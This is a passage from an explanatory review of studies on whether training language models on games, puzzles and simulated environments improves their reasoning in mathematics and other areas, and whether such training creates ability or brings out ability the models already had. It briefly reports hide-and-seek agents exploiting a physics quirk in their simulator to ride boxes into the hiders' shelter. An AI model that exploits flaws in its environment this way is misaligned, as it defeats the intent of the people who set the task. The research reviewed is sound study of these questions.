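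This is a much larger gain than Snake produced on maths, and practice at the format of the games doesn't fully explain it. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the same model on poker alone, all writing their answers in the same way. The version trained by self-play reached an average score of 43.4%. Training against fixed opponents slightly lowered the model's average score, to 33.4% when the opponent was a Gemini model and 29.6% when it was a Mistral model.

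Liu and colleagues think that a model facing a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, while a model playing itself always faces a new challenge. Their results fit this explanation. The model won none of its games against Gemini early in training and 62.5% later, while its win rate against a recent copy of itself stayed just above 50%. But a model that loses every game has little to learn from, so wasted early training may also explain some of the difference between the two methods.

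Imitation also helped, though less. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 25,000 winning games played by a larger Qwen model, which raised its average to 39.7%. Roughly doubling the number of games brought no further improvement. But in the Snake experiment, imitation made the model much worse at maths. This may be because the larger Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before each move, whereas the Snake examples came from a small game-playing network that can't write any.

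### Games compared with mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model directly on 12,000 maths problems. It reached 46.0%, a gain of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 44.5% after training on games, a gain of 10.5 points. If the two runs had equal budgets, the relative transfer of the games is 10.5 ÷ 12.0, or about 0.9, which is high for tic-tac-toe, poker and trading.

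Whichever kind of training came first, however, produced most of the total gain. Maths training after games raised the average by only 2.0 points, and games after maths raised it by only 1.9. The two probably improved much the same skills, because doing both should have helped much more if each had taught different ones.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a later Alibaba model of similar size, using the same learning rate and the same number of attempts per update. One copy trained on 100 games, one on 100 hard maths problems and one on 100 programming problems. They tested all three on Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The test had 3,100 problems of 31 types, and each copy tried every problem three times.

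The untrained model solved 56.0%. Training on code raised this to 59.0%, on maths to 62.3% and on games to 63.5%. The table shows which training produced the highest score in each area, with answers limited to 32,000 tokens. The last column shows the gain from training on games over the untrained model, measured in a separate test with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Area of reasoning | Types of problem | Best training | Gain from games (points) |
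|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 6 | Games | 8.2 |
| ARC (grid puzzles with a hidden rule) | 3 | Games | 14.7 |
| Games | 8 | Games | 12.2 |
| Graphs (networks of points and links) | 5 | Games | 8.7 |
| Cognition (a mixed group) | 7 | Maths | 2.7 |
| Geometry | 2 | Maths | 2.7 |

Some of this is near transfer. Training on games naturally helps with puzzles based on games, and a model trained on grids of symbols has an advantage on ARC, which also uses grids. The algebra result is more surprising, because training on games gave better results than training on maths. Training on maths gave better results in geometry, but there were only two types of geometry problem, so that result could easily change with a different selection of problems.

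The overall lead of 1.2 points is also fragile. Creus Castanyer and colleagues put it between 0.4 and 2.0 points, but this range covers only random variation in the choice of test problems and in the models' answers. They trained each model once, and repeating the training might give a result a point higher or lower. The maths-trained model was ahead when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the two models were too close to separate at 16,000. It also solved slightly more problems at least once in three tries, 74.7% against 74.2%.

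The comparison also put maths at a disadvantage. A program can produce a new maze or Snake board for every attempt, but the maths problems stayed the same throughout. If the maths run also lasted 100 updates, the model attempted each problem about a thousand times. The problems came from a collection of 103,000, so a developer who wanted to improve reasoning through maths would have no reason to use only 100 problems. However, Ngo thought simulated tasks were attractive precisely because they could provide an endless supply of new examples.

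None of these figures measures relative transfer, because Reasoning Gym was not the target of the maths training either. Training on 100 games improved general puzzle-solving about as much as training on 100 maths problems did, but that doesn't show that games are a good substitute for maths problems when the goal is to get better at maths.

Much of the gain may come from reaching an answer sooner. The untrained model hit the 32,000-token limit on 22.6% of its attempts, compared with 6.5% for the game-trained model, whose answers were about a third shorter on average. If every cut-off answer was wrong, the untrained model got about 72% of its finished answers right and the game-trained model about 68%. The lower rate doesn't mean that training made the model's reasoning worse, since the additional problems it finished were probably harder. Getting slightly under half of those additional problems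 right would account for the entire improvement. Training on maths and code also reduced the number of cut-off answers, so fewer cut-offs alone can't explain why training on games did better.

Finishing on time is useful, but it isn't the same as being able to solve harder problems. The distinction between new abilities and better use of old ones matters for all these studies, especially because rewarding random answers can sometimes raise a model's maths score. In the Snake experiment, however, random rewards had almost no effect.

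### More games or more data

Adding a game usually adds data, so a fair test of variety has to keep the total amount of training the same. Liu and colleagues did this by giving every version of their model 400 updates. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later used the same three games and base model, with additional rewards for good reasoning. The averages below cover the eight tests that both teams used.

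| Training games | Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Trading | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Poker | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 41.3 | – |
| All three | 44.5 | 43.3 |

Training on all three games scored highest in both studies, but beat training on poker alone by only 1.1 points in one and 1.4 in the other. Adding tic-tac-toe to poker lowered the average by 2.1 points. When Liu and colleagues repeated their three-game training with different random seeds, the average was 44.5 ± 0.5, so a one-point difference between single runs means little.

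The result from Feng and colleagues is weaker still, because the tests include short exams. One has 30 questions and another has 40, so one more correct answer raises that exam's score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Three such answers account for 1.2 of the 1.4 points by which training on three games beat training on poker in the average score.

The Snake experiment is slightly stronger evidence that variety helps. Training on both Snake and Rotation raised the maths score to 50.6%, about 1.2 points higher than training on either game alone, whereas increasing the Snake data from 16,000 to 36,000 examples had added only half a point. But the model trained on both games did slightly worse than the better single-game model on geometry and on scenes of blocks.

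In *Game-RL*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapted the code of 30 games to generate questions with checkable answers, covering 158 tasks, and used these questions to train several models that accept images. The training improved results on seven outside tests about as much as training on ordinary sets of geometry or chart questions did. Results also improved as games or data were added. This suggests that variety helps, although the effect of more games can be separated from the effect of more data only if the total number of questions stays fixed as the number of games grows.

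Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained on 100 games but did not train a comparison model on only 10 of them, so we can't tell from their result how much the variety contributed. Many of the games also resemble each other, and about a third come from two families built largely around navigating rooms, doors and dungeons. By Tripuraneni and colleagues' measure of diversity, the full set may be much less varied than the number of games suggests.

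In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, models needed thousands of tasks before they stopped relying on memory, yet training on only three games raised language model scores by ten points. Raventós and colleagues started with an untrained network, whereas a pretrained language model already has general methods and may only need to use them more often, which could explain why so few games helped.

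### Which game helps which skill

Xie and colleagues found a plausible match between the games and the areas of maths that improved. Snake takes place on a grid, and the model trained on it did better on questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions. The model trained on Rotation did better on questions about angles and lengths. A general improvement in how the model answers questions would not produce this pattern, so the pattern is some of the best evidence that a game's content matters.

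Liu and colleagues looked for similar links by having models trained on single games play each other at games none of them had practised. In Pig Dice, players can keep rolling to collect points but lose the turn's points if they roll a one. The poker model won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games, and the trading model won 1.1%. The tic-tac-toe model was the best at Snake, and the trading model was the best at a game of deception.

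These differences almost disappeared when the models played Gemini 2.0 Flash instead. The poker model won 98.8% of its games of Pig Dice and the trading model won 98.6%. At Snake, all three models won between 26% and 28% of their games. Playing one another had either exaggerated small differences or exposed weaknesses that don't matter against other opponents.

Most of the benefit appears to be common to all the games. In Liu and colleagues' study, the most helpful single game, poker, raised the average by 9.4 points, and the least helpful, trading, raised it by 6.0. Snake and Rotation improved illustrated maths by nearly the same amount. The skills specific to each game add little to this shared gain, so developers probably can't choose a game for each ability they want.

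### Do habits of reasoning carry over?

Liu and colleagues explain the shared gain by habits of reasoning that are useful in both games and maths. They describe three:

- *Case analysis.* A poker player works out what happens after folding and after calling, then compares the two. A mathematician may solve an equation by trying *n* = 0, *n* = 1 and so on.
- *Expected value.* The player multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds them up. With the lowest card, calling a bet in Kuhn poker loses two chips for certain, while folding loses one.
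- *Pattern recognition.* The player notices that an opponent always bets with a strong card. The mathematician notices that the sum of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by three.

To test this explanation, they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, look for recurring patterns in 290 games of poker and 46,792 attempts at maths problems from different points in training. By the end of training, case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions. Expected value appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the maths solutions, and pattern recognition appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the maths solutions. All three habits became more common as the model trained, and its maths scores rose.

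These counts fit the explanation but are a weak test of it. Two habits that become more common during the same training may share a cause, such as a general tendency to write more organised answers. Matching percentages don't show that anything carried over, because a model could learn case analysis separately in each setting and produce the same figures. The instructions to GPT-4.1 also stated that patterns found in both settings "show transfer", which was the question being studied. A useful control would be to count the same habits in the model trained on maths. If case analysis became just as common there, it would be hard to attribute the increase to poker.

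A model can also apply a habit where it doesn't work. In one of Liu and colleagues' own examples of expected value in maths, the model has to average an expression over all the ways of assigning six numbers to six letters. It multiplies the letters' average values together, as if the values were independent. But each number can be used only once, so this gives the wrong answer unless all the numbers are equal.

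Feng and colleagues tested the idea more directly by rewarding the habits themselves. Their concern was that winning a game reinforces remarks like "King beats Queen" as much as it reinforces a careful comparison of cases. They had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in each game from 0 to 1 for how well it would apply elsewhere, for example whether it would still make sense if "King" became "Option A". It also rated from −1 to 1 whether the reasoning developed during the game. They then changed the size of each adjustment to the model:

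New adjustment = adjustment from the game result × transferability + 0.2 × development

Suppose a win would normally count for 0.6. If the model reasoned in general terms (0.9) and developed its ideas somewhat (0.5), the win counts for 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the model relied on poker lore (0.1) and its reasoning stayed the same throughout (0), it counts for only 0.06. The formula treats losses the same way, so a loss discourages abstract reasoning more than it discourages reliance on poker lore. The transferability rating therefore favours abstract reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning wins games.

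With these rewards, the average over the eight tests rose from 33.1% to 43.3%. When Feng and colleagues ran the original method themselves, it averaged 37.5%, and it scored 45% on one 40-question exam, below the untrained model's 50%. Five human judges who didn't know which model had written what also rated the new model's reasoning as more abstract and better developed.

In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues had reported 44.5% for the original method, slightly more than Feng and colleagues achieved with their additional rewards for reasoning. The earlier runs used about 200 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 30 for Feng and colleagues' runs, so the rewards may make training faster without making the final model better. The human judges read only poker and tic-tac-toe games, so their ratings aren't evidence that the model's maths became more abstract.

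GPT-4's ratings also make it harder to tell whether the games themselves matter, because a model rewarded for clear, well-organised reasoning might improve at maths whatever it is reasoning about. A test would be to give the same rewards for reasoning about something else, such as travel plans, and compare the results.

### Which models improve

The models in these studies have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and most belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Liu and colleagues tried the widest range, and the gains differed greatly:

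| Model | Before games | After games | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The three models that improved most had no instruction tuning. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, and the DeepSeek model had already learned to reason at length. The Llama model gained only two points despite starting with the lowest score in the table, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain its small gain. Games may instead provide much of what a base model would otherwise get from ordinary later training. Alternatively, Llama models may respond less to this kind of reward.

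Results on the games themselves suggest the same thing. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 18.7% of its games on average before training and 59.5% after training on all three games. The ordinary instruction-tuned version won 57.6% without training on the games. At Pig Dice, which was not one of the training games, the base model won 0.2% and the instruction-tuned version 97.6%. A dice game can't require enough skill to explain that gap, so the base model was probably failing to make valid moves.

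The stronger model that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used did not improve at competition maths after training on 100 games. Its attempts at recent competition problems were correct 78.6% of the time before training and 78.4% afterwards. The largest gains in the earlier studies were also in competition maths, but they came from models that started with much lower scores. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, started at 10% or less on the hardest exams.

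Nearly all the tests in these studies consist of short questions with a single correct answer, much like exam mathematics. Programming is the main exception. Feng and colleagues' model improved from 67.9% to 77.9% at writing short functions, though the original method did almost as well. Creus Castanyer and colleagues set a task closer to real work, giving their model real faults in existing software and up to 50 turns to edit the code. After training on games, its success rate fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one set of 500 faults and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another set of 576. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

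## Whether the training creates ability or brings out what was there

Every model in the game experiments had already trained on a huge amount of web text, including many worked maths problems, so the models may have learned nothing about mathematics from Snake and poker. Perhaps they could already reason, and any reward that made them write out their working, or put the answer where the grading program checks for it, would have raised their scores.

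This explanation is elicitation: training makes a model use an ability it already had. Under the alternative, acquisition, the model leaves training able to do something it couldn't do before. The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Test | If training elicits | If training creates ability |
|---|---|---|
| Give the untrained model many attempts | It eventually solves the same problems | The trained model still solves more |
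| Train with random or wrong rewards | Scores rise anyway | Scores stay flat or fall |
| Change the prompt and skip the training | Much of the gain appears | Little of it appears |

Premise 4 of Ngo's argument is that machines can gain general skills from tasks unlike the target. If training on games only brings out skills the model already learned from text, it can't add skills the model didn't learn from text. A developer may not care about the difference, since a model that solves a problem reliably is more useful than one that solves it once in twenty tries.

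### Giving the untrained model more attempts

Researchers often test for elicitation with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Take a test with two problems and these invented success rates:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
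|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 81% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training multiplied the ordinary score by six, but the trained model will never solve problem B, which the untrained model has an 81% chance of solving within 32 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on maths, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In their own training run, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share the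 model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to rarely solved problems. The original model had solved 25 such problems in a school maths set, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by guessing.

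A model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved clearly more problems than the original model, however many attempts each was allowed. So a model can acquire new abilities after pretraining, but the reinforcement learning methods that Yue and colleagues tested mostly made existing ones more reliable.

Pass@k can't distinguish a rare ability from an absent one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 3% chance of solving it within 32. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 97%, and the problem looks newly solvable. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would contain the right answer given an astronomically large number of attempts, but their claim is about numbers of attempts that are practical for a developer.

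### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation more directly by training a model with a useless reward. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in maths, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
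| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before this training, 65% of its answers included code, although it could not run any. It got 61% of those answers right, against 28% of the answers without code. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to about 95%. Shao and colleagues then skipped the training and made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening cut the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama had no such habit.

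Wrong answers may have helped because many of them were nearly right. It is harder to see why random rewards would favour one habit over another. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm's limit on how far one update can change a word's probability, relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, for example, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random rewards push words up and down equally on average, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on rare words, so common habits tend to grow. When the team removed the limit, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

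*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It argues that the limit has too small an effect to explain the result, and credits the model's strength instead, because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by coin toss.

### Leaked test questions

A third explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a maths test released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

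Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on long arithmetic expressions randomly generated by a program, so none could have leaked. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliably helping, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. With correct rewards, the model also exceeded their estimate of the untrained model's best possible performance. This result is one reply to Yue and colleagues, though elsewhere in the study Wu and colleagues used 16 attempts as a plausible ceiling, which is a much lower bar than 128 or 256 attempts.

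Leakage cannot be the whole story, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied OLMo-2, a model whose developers released saved copies from throughout its training. They trained these copies on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards. The results fell into three stages:

| Saved copy | Starting score | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
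|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | Near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of main pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Soon after a switch to curated, task-focused text | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 |

The last average comes from eight runs with random rewards, and their results varied widely. Four reached between 59% and 78%, and the rest did much worse. Mao and colleagues tested 12 copies from the curated stage, and only three gained more than ten points on average from random rewards. This variation may be why other teams saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo.

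In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model, which the instruction helped to bring out.

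They also trained two copies on identical answers with identical random rewards. With one set of answers, the copy from the curated stage gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. The quality of the rewarded answers can't explain that difference, because it was the same for both. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and algorithm settings.

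### What this means for the game experiments

Most of the game studies used Qwen models, and the Llama model that Liu and colleagues tested gained little. This difference is consistent with training bringing out abilities that the Qwen models already had, but the Llama model's earlier instruction tuning may also explain it.

Leaked questions don't by themselves explain a higher score after training on games, because the model had already seen them before that training. But practice at games might help a model retrieve an answer it has memorised, for instance by making it write a fuller solution. The safest tests are therefore new puzzles generated by a program, like those Creus Castanyer and colleagues used, or exams newer than the model.

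Random rewards are also a useful control, and the later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends them along with testing several families of models. The Snake study passed the random-reward test, but the OLMo runs varied so much that such a test needs several runs to be convincing.

The grading program can create a gain too. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, describes a question about average speed that a base model answered with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A common grading program marked this wrong because the letter wasn't in a box. After RL on maths, the model gave the same answer in a box, and the program marked it right. Lyu studied four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after such training, on three non-maths multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points with grading programs from public code, but 4.0 points when Lyu regraded the same answers with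 a program that accepted either form.

The 82% figure doesn't apply to every published gain, because Lyu chose the prompts and the combinations of tests and grading programs. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, formatting accounted for only about 2% of the gain. Still, the models that improved most on text games were small base models without instruction tuning, much like those in Lyu's four pairs. Regrading their stored answers to check for a formatting effect would take little work. Formatting probably isn't the whole explanation, because self-play did far better than fixed opponents with the same answer format.

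### From logic puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, avoided several of these problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model instead of Qwen, and measured success over many attempts. They trained it on only four kinds of logic puzzle, such as joining islands with the right number of bridges, and the main test was 100 very hard maths problems.

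The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so RL would have had nothing to reward. The team therefore started by training it to imitate correct solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model. They then used RL to train two versions of the resulting model, one with a bonus for unusual solutions.

To see how the reasoning changed, the researchers built a classifier that sorts each passage of an answer into one of nine types, including calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis to test, and backtracking (giving up an approach). The last two columns show how often two of these types appeared in an average answer to the maths problems.

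| Stage | Solved, one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Hypotheses | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the puzzles | 1.5% | 16% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| After ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| After RL with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Ordinary RL made the model better at following an approach through. Its longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking roughly doubled. But the model proposed about 70% fewer hypotheses and backtracked 80% less. Maniparambil and colleagues think this is because it learned to recognise the right approach to the training puzzles, so trying others rarely helped. Trying others matters more on hard maths, where the first approach is often wrong.

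The bonus gave extra reward only to correct solutions containing steps to which the model would have assigned low probability before RL. This preserved less common ways of succeeding. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, and the model solved seven more of the 100 problems than it did after ordinary RL.

Maniparambil and colleagues conclude, against Yue and colleagues, that RL on puzzles made new maths problems solvable, but the evidence is thin. With the bonus, the model solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, and missed nine that the ordinary version solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly a quarter of the time. The bonus version gave 104 correct answers in 3,200 attempts, compared with 91 for the ordinary version. Only three of the 24 correct answers to those 16 problems contained the combination of hypothesis and backtracking the team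 was looking for, so the restored habits directly explain few of the extra successes.

Imitation had a clearer effect, especially on easier problems. On a 2025 competition exam, it raised success within 32 attempts from 34% to 73%, and RL then added two to four points. The transfer from puzzles to maths is striking, but a stronger model wrote the solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can extend what a weaker one solves. Imitation also made the model's answers longer, from about three classified passages to about 20 on the hardest problems. A model that learns to work at length may make better use of maths it already knows, which would be elicitation. Training the same model to imitate equally long answers that involve no logical puzzle would help test this.

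### From mathematics to other skills

A developer might use maths as a non-target task if maths training improves unrelated skills. Huan and colleagues audited 20 or more maths-trained models and found that most did not transfer their gains to other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than fine-tuned ones, many of which had become worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

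Their controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, either by having it imitate a larger model's long solutions or by RL.

| Test (score, %) | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
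| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods taught the model to do well at maths, but imitation also made it much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues attribute this to how far each method moved the model from its starting point. In one example, they asked for a resignation email and checked which words or word pieces the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 after RL and 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were remarks like "Wait" and "Hmm", because the model trained by imitation had learned to deliberate even where the task didn't call for it.

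In the 2026 version of the study, Huan and colleagues now argue that transfer depends on whether the model trains on text it generated itself (on-policy training), rather than on RL itself, as they previously held. Supervised training on such text can also transfer well. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own text, so training on it should change the model's other behavior less than training on text from another source would.

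RL makes small changes, as one would expect if the abilities were mostly there already. Some of the gains also look like elicitation. A score of 10% on questions about a conversation is suspiciously low for a model of this size, and maths problems don't teach a model to follow a conversation, so it may have begun to answer in a form that the grading program accepts. The 11-point gain in programming is harder to attribute to elicitation, although Qwen's pretraining included plenty of code and the experiment didn't measure success over many attempts.

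### The experiment that would separate them

A good experiment would start with several families of models whose pretraining data is public. Three copies of each model would train on the same varied games, one with correct rewards, one with random rewards, and one with rewards only for writing long answers in the right format. A fourth copy would get no training, only the best prompt the researchers could find. Every copy would then get hundreds of attempts at each of a set of newly generated problems in several fields, graded by a program that reads answers in any form. If training on the games only brings out existing ability, the other three copies should achieve most of the gain that correct rewards produce, and the untrained copy should catch up as attempts increase. If the training creates ability, a gap should remain even at hundreds of attempts.

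A stronger version would also vary the pretraining. Researchers could remove all text that demonstrates a particular skill, such as reasoning about hidden information, and test whether training on card games produces it. This would address the main weakness of pass@k, because the researchers would know the skill had been missing and not just rare.

Nobody appears to have run either version in full. Mao and colleagues came closest. They used public models, fresh problems and random rewards, but they trained and tested on the same kind of problem and left the study of many attempts to future work. Xie and colleagues used games and random rewards, but only a single Qwen model. Maniparambil and colleagues used puzzles, a different family of models and many attempts, but no random rewards, and they began RL only after training their models to imitate a stronger one. Agents that learn from scratch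 in simulated worlds avoid the difficulty because they have no pretrained ability to bring out.

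## Training agents in many environments

OpenAI in 2019 and DeepMind in 2021 ran the best-known experiments with agents that start from random parameters. Any abilities these agents have at the end come from training.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. At each step, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. The reward never depended on the boxes or ramps.

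The agents trained by self-play, so each side's progress gave the other a new problem. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them in place as a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the area. The researchers expected no further progress, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well. When the team made the starting layouts less random, fewer of these strategies appeared.

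Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere by giving them five new tasks with the same bodies and kinds of object. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

| New task | Hide-and-seek agents against the others |
|---|---|
| Lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better |
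| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better |
| Count boxes that have gone out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as from scratch, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most surprising, since these agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the skill was entangled with the agents' other behavior, so further training couldn't easily separate it and apply it to a cylinder. They suspect the three successes came from reusing features, such as ways of keeping track of objects, and that reusing a whole skill is much harder. Agents from later in training did better on the navigation tests, which depend on memory, but not on the building tests, so clever strategies in the game were a poor predictor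 of what the agents could do outside it. Baker and colleagues expected that more diverse environments, in which agents use a skill in many contexts, might produce skills that transfer better.

### XLand

The goal of hide-and-seek never changes. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) varied the goal as well as the surroundings. They built XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds from a set of tiles, adds objects in three colours and four shapes, and generates the goals. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as being near, standing on, seeing or holding something, with "and", "or" and "not". Hide-and-seek needs only one condition for each player, while a more complex goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to stay near the yellow sphere while in sight of an opponent.

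Most tasks drawn at random from such a large space teach the agent little, because it either succeeds already or has no chance. XLand's training program therefore tested each candidate task first and kept it if the agent didn't yet do well at it but clearly beat a simple control policy. The program adjusted these criteria as the agents improved. Training also ran in generations, and each new generation of agents learned at first from the previous one. Reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks did not produce a broadly capable agent, and filtering tasks this way worked much better than drawing them uniformly.

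After playing 700,000 different games, the final agent scored in every held-out task that a person could solve, including versions of capture the flag and tag. This is a low standard. A game lasts 900 steps and an agent earns reward at every step when its goal is met, so meeting the goal once by accident counts as scoring. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's habits as useful in general but not the best way to do any one task. For example, it experimented until it recognised that it had met its goal, which works in many games but wastes time in most of them.

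Capture the flag was also partly familiar to the agent. The agent had never played it, but had encountered coloured floors, movable cubes and gadgets for removing an opponent in thousands of other games, so it had to combine these parts in a new way. That requires more generalization than facing a new opponent at chess, but much less than going from Snake to mathematics.

Further training gives better evidence that the XLand agent learned something reusable. With 100 million steps of practice on a new task, which took DeepMind about half an hour of computing time, it could improve drastically, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. But at 900 steps per two-minute game, 100 million steps is about 110,000 games, or five months of continuous play, which is far longer than a person needs to learn tag.

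DeepMind addressed this slowness in its next system, AdA (2023). AdA trained on a larger version of XLand and played each task several times in a row, with a memory of its earlier attempts. It learned to explore in its first attempts so that it could succeed in later ones. On held-out tasks it adapted within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without any change to its parameters. It adapted better with a larger network or a richer pool of training tasks. This is close to the fast learning that Ngo hoped for, although all the tasks were in XLand.

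Most developers no longer train agents from random parameters, as was done for hide-and-seek, XLand and AdA. In November 2025, DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model. SIMA 2 follows instructions in commercial video games, including some it has never played, and can practise in new worlds on tasks that Gemini sets and grades. It is far more useful than the XLand agent, but its results are harder to interpret as evidence about training, because Gemini had already learned from text what an axe or a campfire is for.

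### Varying the number and kind of environments

An environment for training a language model may be a puzzle generator, a copy of a shopping website, or a computer that the model operates by typing commands. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to enlarge this training: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks in the same environment (such as a thousand spreadsheet exercises), and more environments.

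*RLVE* (2025) tested the third. Its environments are programs that generate problems and check the answers. The researchers trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training setup, and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better with each larger set. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so the smallest set was the same single environment for all four models. An unlucky choice of that environment would have lowered all their results at that size, but it can't explain the improvement from 16 to 256.

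The kind of environment can matter more than the number. While developing DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had AI agents write 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools and an automatic check. One task was to plan a trip under many constraints. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved the model on three outside tests of tool use, but training only on programming and web search did not, even though both involve long sequences of actions.

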